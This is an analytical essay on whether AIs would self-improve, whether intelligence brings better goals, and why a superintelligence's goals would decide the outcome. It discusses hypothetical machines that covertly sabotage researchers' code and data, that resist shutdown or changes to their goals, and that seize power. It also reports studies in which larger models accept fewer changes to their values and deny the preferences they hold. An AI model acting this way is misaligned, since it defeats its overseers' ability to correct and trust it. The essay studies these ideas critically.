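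In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more probable, building a more intelligent successor promotes a machine's goal only if the successor is likely enough to pursue that goal.

### Why a machine might fear its successor

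The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that many machines would consider improving themselves and decide against it. He starts from the usual case for worrying about AI, which is that a highly capable system can have almost any goal, that systems with very different goals have reason to seek power and resources, and that alignment is hard. None of these premises requires the system's maker to be human, so if they give people reason to fear a more capable machine, they also give a machine reason to fear a more capable successor. Salib says "fear" can be read as a metaphor, since the argument requires only that the machine choose actions that serve its goals. Below, an "aligned" successor is one that shares the goals of the machine that built it, whether or not those goals are good for people.

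Suppose a paper clip machine builds a stronger machine to collect steel. The steel collector may dismantle the hardware that the paper clip machine runs on, so the two should share a goal. Training the successor on the same objective (the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training) may not achieve this, because objectives usually give a machine credit only for what it does itself. A successor that learns to maximize its own output has a reason to take its maker's steel.

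The paper clip machine could instead have both of them scored on one shared total, which would remove the competition. Salib argues that even this isn't enough because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that only correlated with the objective during training.

Salib's main example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent moved around a maze that contained keys and locked chests. It needed a key for each chest and received a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already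 had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

The researchers had correctly rewarded the agent for opening chests in every training maze, but it had learned something closer to "collect keys". Nobody could have seen this from those mazes, where both goals called for nearly the same actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later study of how to reduce the problem, uses mazes with up to ten keys and ten chests. Layouts with ten keys and three chests mostly separate the two goals, because an agent that values keys for their own sake makes long detours to get them. A machine that wanted to check its successor would also have to think of a test that separates the intended goal from similar ones.

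So Salib's paper clip machine may have learned to value bending metal into the right shape rather than paper clips as such. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. That successor would serve the shared objective better but would be a disaster by the original machine's values. The machine can't just copy its learned goal into the successor, because billions of numerical parameters jointly encode that goal and the machine would first have to work out how to read them, which is the same task human alignment researchers face.

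The maze experiment shows only that goal misgeneralization can happen. Salib has further reasons for expecting it in capable systems. Many goals correlate with any given training objective, so the one a system happens to find early is probably not the objective itself, and later training builds on that goal. Concrete goals are also easier to plan for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but it is easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast than by thinking about descendants. And developers tend to discard systems that show signs of pursuing the score directly, because such systems often cheat. These reasons make some mismatch between a machine's goals and its successor's likely, but the mismatch could be small, and a machine might tolerate that.

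### An earlier economic model

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a related conclusion by a different argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The paper models an economy in which any agent can take everything a weaker agent has. A paper clip machine starts out with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on specialist AIs, and that gaining power takes a specialist whose goal is power. This specialist would soon be stronger than the paper clip machine and would use all the resources to become stronger still, leaving nothing for paper clips. The paper clip machine can foresee this, so it never switches the specialist on.

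The machine might try to design a specialist AI that hands over the power it gains and then stops. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be quite certain that it had gained enough power or that it was no longer needed.

In the model, the paper clip machine does switch on research specialists, since they can't seize anything. Gans therefore gives a reason why a machine might avoid seeking power, but not why it would avoid research, which an intelligence explosion depends on. Research and power also seem unlikely to stay separate, because a machine that had learned to make paper clips out of anything would know a good deal that could help it take things from others.

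Salib calls Gans's paper excellent but considers its assumptions debatable, and his own argument does not rely on them. Gans concedes that the danger returns if a single machine can improve while committing itself to its original goals.

### When the risk is worth taking

Even if Salib is right about the danger, a machine might still have reason to improve itself, depending on what it stands to lose. Suppose an aligned successor is worth 1 to the machine, a misaligned one is worth 0, and remaining unchanged has some value *v* in between. If the chance of an aligned successor is *p*, improving is worth *p* on average, so the machine should improve when *p* is greater than *v*. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

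| The machine's situation | Value of staying as it is | Value of a misaligned successor | Chance of alignment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is secure | 0.6 | 0 | more than 60% |
| Its owner is about to replace it | 0.05 | 0 | more than 5% |
| It is secure, and a misaligned successor would still do some of what it wants | 0.6 | 0.3 | more than 43% |
| A rival has a 50% chance of destroying it unless it improves now | 0.3 | 0 | more than 30% |

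If the chance of alignment is one in ten, a secure machine should not improve itself, but a machine whose owner is about to replace it should take the risk. The third row shows why the size of the mismatch in goals matters. If a successor that prefers casting would still bend a little metal, the original machine can accept a lower chance of alignment.

This is a problem for Salib's argument. He says that people who develop a better model are likely to stop running the old one, and he gives this as one reason for machines to obstruct human research. But a machine that fails to stop the research is about to lose nearly everything, so it has reason to risk building a successor of its own. Not every machine would see replacement as a loss, however. If a machine's goal is for patients to recover, a better machine that takes over the work may serve that goal well.

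The machine could also wait and work on alignment. Suppose a year of research would raise a secure machine's chance of building an aligned successor from 50% to 80%, and it runs a 10% risk of losing everything in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.6 for never improving and 0.5 for improving at once. Such a cautious machine delays an intelligence explosion but doesn't prevent one.

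### Which ability comes first?

Salib also expects a delay. Its length depends on the order in which machines become able to improve themselves, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align the improved system with themselves. The table lists his six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the machine does | Salib's initial rating of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
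| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Only the two rows where alignment comes last contain a machine that could improve itself but declines to. The danger ratings are also not entirely consistent. If a machine recognises the risk, then solves alignment, and only then becomes able to improve itself, it has no reason left to wait. It will behave just like a machine that solved alignment before recognising the risk, yet Salib rates the danger as low in one case and high in the other.

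Salib thinks that "risk, improvement, alignment" is by far the most likely order, because he expects machines to master easier problems before harder ones. To recognise the risk, a machine must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs the same understanding plus expertise in machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable machine than to build one with the right goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

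Salib therefore predicts that progress will reach a plateau once machines are roughly as capable as an average person, "at least if the AIs have any say". The machines would understand the danger and wait, which would give people a chance to solve alignment before the machines do. Salib thinks it would also be good news if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, because people can already improve AI and so would probably solve alignment soon.

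The argument's weak point is its assumption that a machine that recognises a risk will act on it. Salib's evidence about machines is that GPT-4, which was available when his first version (2023) appeared, could explain the arguments and apply them to AI systems that build other AI systems. But a system can explain a danger without acting on it. To act, it would also need a goal that the danger threatens and a tendency to let that goal guide its work. Those are matters of motivation, which can't be inferred from a ranking of abilities by difficulty.

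Events since then have not supported the prediction. AI research has sped up even though alignment remains unsolved, and unwilling machines don't seem to be one of the main things holding it back. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the systems have had little control over the research.

### Improvement without a new set of goals

A machine may not need to build or train anything new to improve. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised this objection while interviewing Salib for the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (2024). The worry that a principal can't control an agent seems to disappear when the principal improves itself. Salib replied that a machine that adds parameters to its own network and resumes training runs the same risk as one that trains a successor from scratch, because the new training may change its values.

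That deals with retraining, but a machine could also run on faster chips, use better software or hand parts of its work to narrow programs with no wider goals, and none of these obviously changes what it values. Salib's paper discusses two such methods, copying and better hardware. Exact copies have identical goals, but if the goal is to maximize the metal that *this* machine bends, each copy is a competitor. Salib grants that better hardware is relatively low-risk, though he thinks people might notice a machine building a chip factory, and that a huge increase in speed might change the machine's priorities.

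His point about copies doesn't cover every case, because the machine could make copies that shut down as soon as they finish a task. And if a modest upgrade has a 95% chance of leaving the machine's goals intact, even the secure machine in the example should go ahead with it, though small risks might add up over many generations. The upgrade might then make the machine more cautious about larger changes. If it raises the value of staying as it is from 0.6 to 0.8, the machine needs better than an 80% chance of alignment before it trains a successor. But the upgrade may also make the machine better at alignment. Salib's argument is therefore much stronger against drastic changes than against gradual ones. A machine that never took a serious risk with its goals might still achieve Chalmers's combination of a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed.

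### Machines that don't mind

Fear of a successor also requires a machine to care what happens after it has finished its work. A machine whose only goal is to complete its current programming task has no reason to consider what the program is for. Drexler's AI services would improve AI in this way. Salib regards systems with no awareness of their own goals as a serious danger and wants people to scrutinize attempts to build them, but he doesn't count their work as self-improvement in the relevant sense. That choice is legitimate because he is replying to an argument about rational agents, but it leaves one of the likelier routes to an intelligence explosion outside his conclusion.

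In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. If they are right, even a machine with lasting goals could let an upgrade change them without being irrational. Their argument applies less well when the machine builds a separate successor, because the original machine still has its goal and now has a rival. And a machine that compares possible futures by its present goals would still tend to avoid an upgrade that would change them, whether or not rationality requires this.

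Indifferent machines matter even if they are rare, because a single willing machine may be enough to keep an explosion going. Salib answers that cautious machines might coordinate better than people do, because there may be only a few of them at first, exact copies may be able to predict each other, and machines might prove their intentions by showing each other their code. He acknowledges in a footnote that showing code works only if the machines can understand the relevant parts. But machines that could read each other's intentions that well might also be able to check a successor's goals, so they would have less to fear from building one.

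The post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* likewise suggests that AI systems may differ from people in their ability to coordinate. A less hopeful reply to the post says that an AI system might reason that if it refuses to build its successor, another company's AI will do so anyway. It would also be under pressure to believe whatever makes it a more productive researcher, such as that its current alignment methods are probably good enough. In the decision example, the machine becomes more willing to build because the rival lowers the value of staying as it is and the convenient belief raises its estimate of *p*.

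### Refusing without the power to refuse

A machine's reluctance to improve itself matters only if the machine can act on it. Salib accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels without self-improving systems. In the interview, he added that the leading companies are deliberately building models that will be good at improving AI.

If a model openly refused to help, its developer could retrain it or use another model. Salib therefore considers covert resistance, in which machines spoil researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or produce false results that lead to dead ends. He suggests that machines might prevent people from destroying themselves this way. But secret sabotage would also be a serious failure of alignment with the developer. A developer who discovered it would have strong reason to train it out, and if that training worked, the next model would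 be more willing to build successors.

So reluctance is most likely to work as a motivational defeater in a machine that its developers no longer control. But people would presumably be trying to shut such a machine down. If they had a good chance of succeeding, the machine would have little to lose and might rationally risk building a successor.

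## Does greater intelligence bring better goals?

A machine might hold back from building a more intelligent successor, as Salib describes, because the successor could have different goals. If intelligence reliably brought good goals, a paper clip machine would have even more reason to hold back, since its successor would be sure to give up paper clips, but people would have less to worry about. Developers would only have to make AI capable enough and good motivation would follow, so motivation would no longer be a separate factor. In the earlier table of invented risks, no system could be both strong and hostile, the combination that accounts for nearly all the danger.

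### The orthogonality thesis

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence does not in itself bring better goals, because almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use that skill to cure diseases or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

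The word "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with how the system makes decisions, and that may take some intelligence. And a machine that can modify itself and has an urgent goal of being stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions favours good goals. Bostrom expects it to be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with anything like human values.

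The answer depends largely on how intelligence is defined. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, when he doesn't care about it at all. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example, schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays. Someone who thinks intelligence includes good judgement about what is worth wanting can therefore reject Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and still agree with him about what a particular machine would do.

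In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as mathematical idealizations and as physical machines. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds a stronger version, that a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. If an alien credibly offered a million dollars for every paper clip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. This illustrates that planning doesn't depend on whether the goal is worthwhile. But these people want paper clips only as a way to get the money, so the example doesn't help us judge how easily a machine could come to want paper clips for their own sake.

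### Possible and likely

Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, not how easy they are to build. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks people tend to forget this limit. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) points out that thermodynamics allows, in principle, for your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about this. He wants to know which goals are likely to go with which kinds of intelligence in practice.

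He accepts that most possible minds might not care about people, but argues that the minds people build and teach, and their descendants, are not random draws from all possible minds. He complains that Bostrom's book argues carefully that disaster is possible, while its tone and chapter titles (one is "Is the default outcome doom?") suggest that it is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the same accusation and calls the move a motte and bailey, in which someone relies on an ambitious claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

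The logic of this complaint is sound. Suppose a million goals are compatible with high intelligence and only ten of them are good for people. A goal picked at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being good. But if a training method produced one of the ten good goals half the time, the chance would be one half, no matter how many bad goals were possible. The odds depend on how people make the machine, and the orthogonality thesis covers only which goals are possible.

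But the complaint doesn't show that the odds are good. Researchers had always rewarded the agent for opening chests, so it wasn't a random draw either, yet it learned to collect keys. Goertzel thinks our uncertainty doesn't justify a high probability of disaster, but it doesn't justify a low one either.

Goals might also change with intelligence without getting any better. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that when AI systems compete and improve themselves, goals that favour intelligence and keeping options open have an advantage. The process would tend towards intelligence for its own sake rather than human morality or paper clips. Goertzel similarly expects that a system free to build any successor would usually defeat one committed to preserving its own identity and goals. If both are right, intelligence and goals are related among the systems that survive, but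 this does not make people any safer.

### Hume, Kant and a morality explosion

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason can determine what anyone should want. As Chalmers summarizes the dispute, David Hume held that it can't, so a system could have any values at all, however intelligent and rational it was. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

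Chalmers applies this to AI. If intelligence goes with rationality, and rationality goes with morality, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion". The resulting systems would be as far beyond us morally as they were intellectually, and presumably benign. But people would find it harder to control the values of later systems, which might reject their makers' values as irrational.

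Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain. He points out several ways the Kantian argument could fail. A system may be intelligent without being rational. Kant's kind of rationality may already have morality built into it, in which case a machine could be extremely clever without being rational in that sense. Or intelligence may affect a system's values without making them more moral.

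Intelligence and morality may have almost no correlation even if both correlate fairly strongly with rationality. If each of those correlations is *r*, the correlation between intelligence and morality can be as low as 2*r*² − 1, which is −0.02 for *r* = 0.7 and 0.62 for *r* = 0.9. The Kantian therefore needs both correlations with rationality to be very strong, or a further reason to think that intelligence and morality are correlated.

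The Humean picture also has a weakness. People who discuss AI usually imagine goals in one part of the system and reasoning in another. Chalmers accepts that engineers can build systems this way, but he doubts that every AI will work like this or that the design is obviously a good one. He is also unsure whether people work this way.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume were wrong and some beliefs could motivate action by themselves. A strong enough desire might outweigh those beliefs, or a machine might become highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might even be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

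*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) lists three conditions that must hold for intelligence to guarantee morality: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if all three conditions hold, a moral superintelligence may not act in humans' interests. If pleasure is the only thing that matters, it should turn as much matter as it can into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains.

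These conditions have substantial support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, had 41% in favour and 45% against.

But Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that internalism gives no protection even if it is true, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Some people may understand morality very well, and even write excellent papers on ethics, without feeling any need to act on it. An internalist can accept that such people could exist and deny only that they sincerely judge that they ought to act. Similarly, if a machine told us that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paper clips,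 an internalist would conclude that it hadn't made a real moral judgement.

A more modest argument is that moral ability and general intelligence develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to notice what matters morally depends on learning to notice what matters for other purposes, and vice versa. If so, an immoral superintelligence would be possible but hard to make. Railton draws partly on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. In a short summary of the paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception.

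All of this evidence comes from humans, who share most of their biology and depend on one another from birth. As Lewontin warned, a pattern in one population may disappear in another. AI research so far seems to support the opposite conclusion. Dung notes that developers can train systems to pursue almost any score, and that some game-playing systems ended up moving in circles indefinitely because this earned them points. But those systems were narrow, and Dung leaves open whether a system that can do many complicated real-world tasks could learn from such a wide variety of rewards.

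### A machine that chooses its own motives

An intelligent machine might improve its motives deliberately. The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore proposed this in a message to an internet mailing list. The argument of Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, goes roughly as follows:

1. The machine has an intellect and, separately, modules that determine what it finds pleasant. At first it has only a curiosity module.
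2. It studies its own design and learns that its pleasure in discovery comes from this module.
3. It realizes that it could install others, and so could come to enjoy anything, including making paper clips.
4. Its present pleasures can't settle which ones to install, because it is choosing what will please it in future.
5. Some motives, including murder, paper clips and plain indifference to others, could sooner or later lead it to destroy all sentient beings. Compassion would limit its later choices and prevent this.
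6. The machine knows that sentient beings are rare, and that its own thinking is a product of theirs. It therefore sides with them and chooses compassion.

Loosemore didn't consider this outcome a law of nature. He thought a machine with no criteria either way would be "slightly inclined" towards compassion. The first machine to choose compassion would then shut down its rivals until it had redesigned their motives as well.

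Brian Atkins, another member of the list, had asked where in a paper clip machine's software the decision to override its goal would happen. Loosemore replied that he sometimes shouted at his son under stress, and afterwards regretted it so much that he would switch off his anger permanently if he could. He thought this wish came from self-knowledge and not from any other motive.

That seems wrong. He presumably regrets shouting because he loves his son, so he is judging one motive by another. A machine motivated only by curiosity has no second motive to judge it by. Step 6 has the same problem, because the rarity of sentient beings is a reason to protect them only for someone who already cares about rare things or sentient beings. Curiosity might supply a reason to protect people, since they are more interesting to study alive than dead, but it might equally supply a reason to experiment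 on them.

Loosemore makes a good case that a machine able to edit its motives may end up with very different ones, and that its designers may not be able to predict them. Giving the first machine the right goals may therefore not be enough. But this is no reason to expect the changes to be improvements, and if the first machine is going to suppress all its rivals, a slight inclination toward better goals is not much to rely on.

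### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Loosemore's later argument requires only that the machine notice it has made a mistake, not that it choose new values. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues against a well-known kind of scenario in which people program a superintelligence to maximize human happiness. The superintelligence finds that the easiest way is to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, and does so by force.

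Loosemore thinks this is incoherent. A machine clever enough to overpower everyone must also know that people are protesting and that its designers never meant this. It must know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date and it has to cut short its searches for an answer. To carry on, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a superintelligence would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to let many weak considerations shape each decision, as he believes human brains do, instead of relying on a single explicit goal.

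The contradiction depends on the machine's goal. The table shows three goals that designers might give a machine, by accident or on purpose, and how a machine with each goal would respond to the same protest.

| The machine's goal | What it learns from the protest | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the designers meant | It has misunderstood them | Stops |
| Make people happy, in the ordinary sense | It may be wrong about happiness | Reconsiders |
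| Raise dopamine levels in human brains | The designers meant something else | Carries on |

The third machine has made no mistake about the world. It may understand its designers better than they understand themselves, but its goal isn't to do what they intended. Similarly, a salesperson who earns a commission on every signed contract may know that the company wants customers who stay, and still sell to people who will cancel within a month. Better understanding would make the salesperson more skilled at making these sales, but it wouldn't make them more loyal to the company.

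Loosemore suggests that designers could add code that checks the machine's plans against their intentions. In a passage Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore finds this odd, because the machine is supposed to ask before it acts. He is right if the rule is "ask first, and obey the answer". But if the goal is only that the programmers end up satisfied, the machine can achieve it by rewiring them before it asks. Either way, the designers have to add the check and get it right, because greater intelligence doesn't provide it.

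His argument works better against the idea that a superintelligence would take every word literally. He also expected successful AI to have more in common with neural networks than with systems of explicit logic, and today's language models are neural networks that usually interpret requests in context. That makes a misunderstanding about happiness less likely, but it doesn't ensure that training gives a model the goal of doing what people mean.

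### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring a more general charge. The usual case for AI risk, as they reconstruct it, has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. The orthogonality thesis is true.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning it could end humanity. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, the full range of human abilities at a higher level, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Human abilities include thinking about whether our goals are good and sometimes changing them. A machine with general intelligence could do the same, so Müller and Cannon don't think the second premise holds for it. A machine with only instrumental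 intelligence, such as a Go-playing program, seems to be no threat because it never considers anything beyond the board.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, such a program can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary, and ask why a program that can think beyond the game about its power supply can't also question its goal.

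Häggström argues that a paper clip machine could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would have only its present goal to judge by, so goal-content integrity would nearly always lead it to keep that goal. He gives an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and every paper clip it finds unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paper clips if it does. The machine then changes its goal because doing so will result in more paper clips.

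The Go program can also consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means fewer wins at Go, the program will correctly conclude that it isn't. If "bad" means more suffering, the program can agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care. Dung likewise thinks a superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher in the world without wanting to act morally. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply, but say it needs a proper defence, including an explanation of how anyone could have moral insight without moral motivation. Dung partly provides this defence with the example of people who understand ethics but are unmoved by it.

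The charge of ambiguity therefore seems to fail. The case for risk can define intelligence throughout as the ability to plan well in the real world, as long as a machine with that ability could be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon also concede that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström admits, however, that his reply assumes a machine can have a stable final goal against which it judges everything else, which is part of what critics doubt. People don't seem to have such a goal. We have many half-formed goals and use some to criticize others. An AI trained on human writing might be similar, and reflection might then change its goals a good deal.

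Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine reflects, and asks where it could come to rest. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a limited number of resting places, some good and some terrible. In that case, reflection could improve a machine's goals, but only if they started close enough to a good resting place, and alignment would mean ensuring that they did.

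### Do language models' values improve with scale?

Language models offer some evidence, because researchers can compare weak models with strong ones. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices. Each outcome has an average value μ to the model and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

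P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are one unit apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. The more accurately such scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, which they measured with a test of general knowledge. Another sign of coherence is the absence of cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the outcome they had scored highest more than 60% of the time.

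The preferences did not simply become better, as the table shows.

| What the study measured | What happened in larger models |
|---|---|
| Coherence of preferences | Increased |
| Similarity to other models' preferences | Increased |
| Preference for gaining power by coercion | Decreased, though some capable models were exceptions |
| Preference for gaining power in other ways | Moderate, with no clear trend |
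| Acceptance of future changes to their own values | Decreased |

The decrease in the preference for coercion is good news. The last row is worrying if a model's values are bad, though it might be useful if they are good. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

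Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models are growing more similar simply because developers train them on much the same text. A follower of Kant might instead explain the similarity by saying that intelligent systems are all discovering the same moral truths, but it would be strange for those truths to include such an exchange rate between Japanese and American lives.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the ranking procedure with seven newer models and correctly predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices. But their attempts to use these preferences to make models work harder had no reliable effect. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without the ranking guiding its behavior, and such a ranking is not motivation in the sense that matters here.

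In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between options and then start work on the one they chose. When the options were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The correlation was −0.67, and it weakened to −0.60 after the researchers removed models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second. For professional tasks, the same step left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. More capable models may therefore seem more coherent partly because the order of the options sways them less.

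The content of these preferences was mixed too. On the study's scale, the odds were about two to one against a model choosing a question with a high risk of harm over an otherwise similar one, and about six to one against it choosing a question whose honest answer the person wouldn't want to hear. More capable models were also more averse to tedious work. That preference is morally neutral, and the researchers doubt that anyone deliberately trained it into them.

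Other work on coherence is less clear-cut. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that models can choose like textbook rational agents in economic problems, but they distinguish this from being unaffected by irrelevant details. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence, and one by Huang and others in which models professed almost identical values but often behaved in ways quite unlike those values. Loosemore's critics would expect this gap between knowing and doing.

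None of these comparisons isolates the effect of intelligence. Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in their data and in how developers trained them to behave, so those differences may explain why a value improves with scale. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its political bias fell, including in situations that weren't part of the retraining. If developers can change a model's preferences without making it more intelligent, they can presumably make those preferences worse as well.

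## Why would a superintelligence's goals decide the outcome?

If developers can make a model's preferences better or worse without changing its intelligence, the outcome of an intelligence explosion could depend on which preferences its last generation of systems has. The strongest case for this claim about outcome has three premises:

1. A superintelligence can largely get what it aims at.
2. Its aims may leave out some of the things that people value.
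3. Whatever they leave out takes up matter, energy or space that the superintelligence could use for its aims, so it will use those things up.

If all three are true, people stand to lose whatever a superintelligence's aims leave out. But if its aims included everything important, it would use the same power to bring about most of what people want. So once capability is very high, whether the future is very good or very bad depends on those aims.

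Chalmers points out that goals merely neutral towards humans, without any hostility, are enough for disaster. If a system values scientific progress and is indifferent to human existence, people can't expect to survive in the long run. If it values people only as one kind of intelligent life among many, their survival is still uncertain.

### MIRI's position

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, leading figures at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold the most pessimistic version of this view. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2026) states the claim slightly more cautiously, saying that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning and reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments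 act aggressively and soon.

The argument is that long tasks run into obstacles nobody planned for, so a system that can finish them must keep looking for new routes to its goal. The chess program Stockfish already behaves this way within a game. It never goes easy on an opponent, and it changes its plans as soon as something blocks them. A much more capable machine with the goal of moving a ball up a hill would treat a person in the way as an obstacle, much like a wall, and would treat attempts to switch it off or change its goal the same way.

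MIRI also expects the goal to be the wrong one. Developers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals, and they can't yet check which goals produce that behaviour. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and people ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served that purpose only until they invented junk food. MIRI thinks developers are a long way from being able to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, even a badly chosen one. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and MIRI therefore expects a different kind of disaster from his.

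*The problem* (2025), a version of the same statement on the forum LessWrong, adds that most possible goals would be very bad for us. As Goertzel complained about Bostrom, this is weak evidence about the odds of a bad outcome without an account of how training selects a goal. MIRI offers an account by comparing training with natural selection, but the comparison is better evidence that a machine's goals will differ from the intended ones than that the difference will kill everyone.

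MIRI thinks a superintelligence's goals would decide the outcome, but it wants to stop people from building one. These positions are consistent because, if nobody can choose a superintelligence's goals, people can only decide whether to build it.

### What strong optimization does to an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a mathematical version of the argument. Their model makes four main assumptions:

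- People value several features of the world, and more of each is always better.
- Resources are limited, so raising one feature eventually means lowering another.
- The machine's goal covers some of these features but not all of them.
- The machine keeps going until it has achieved its goal as fully as it can.

If the world then settles into a final state, every feature that the goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the goal includes. This would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

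Suppose there are 10 units to divide between A and B. People value the result at √A + √B, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The machine cares only about A.

| Units moved from B to A | A | B | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

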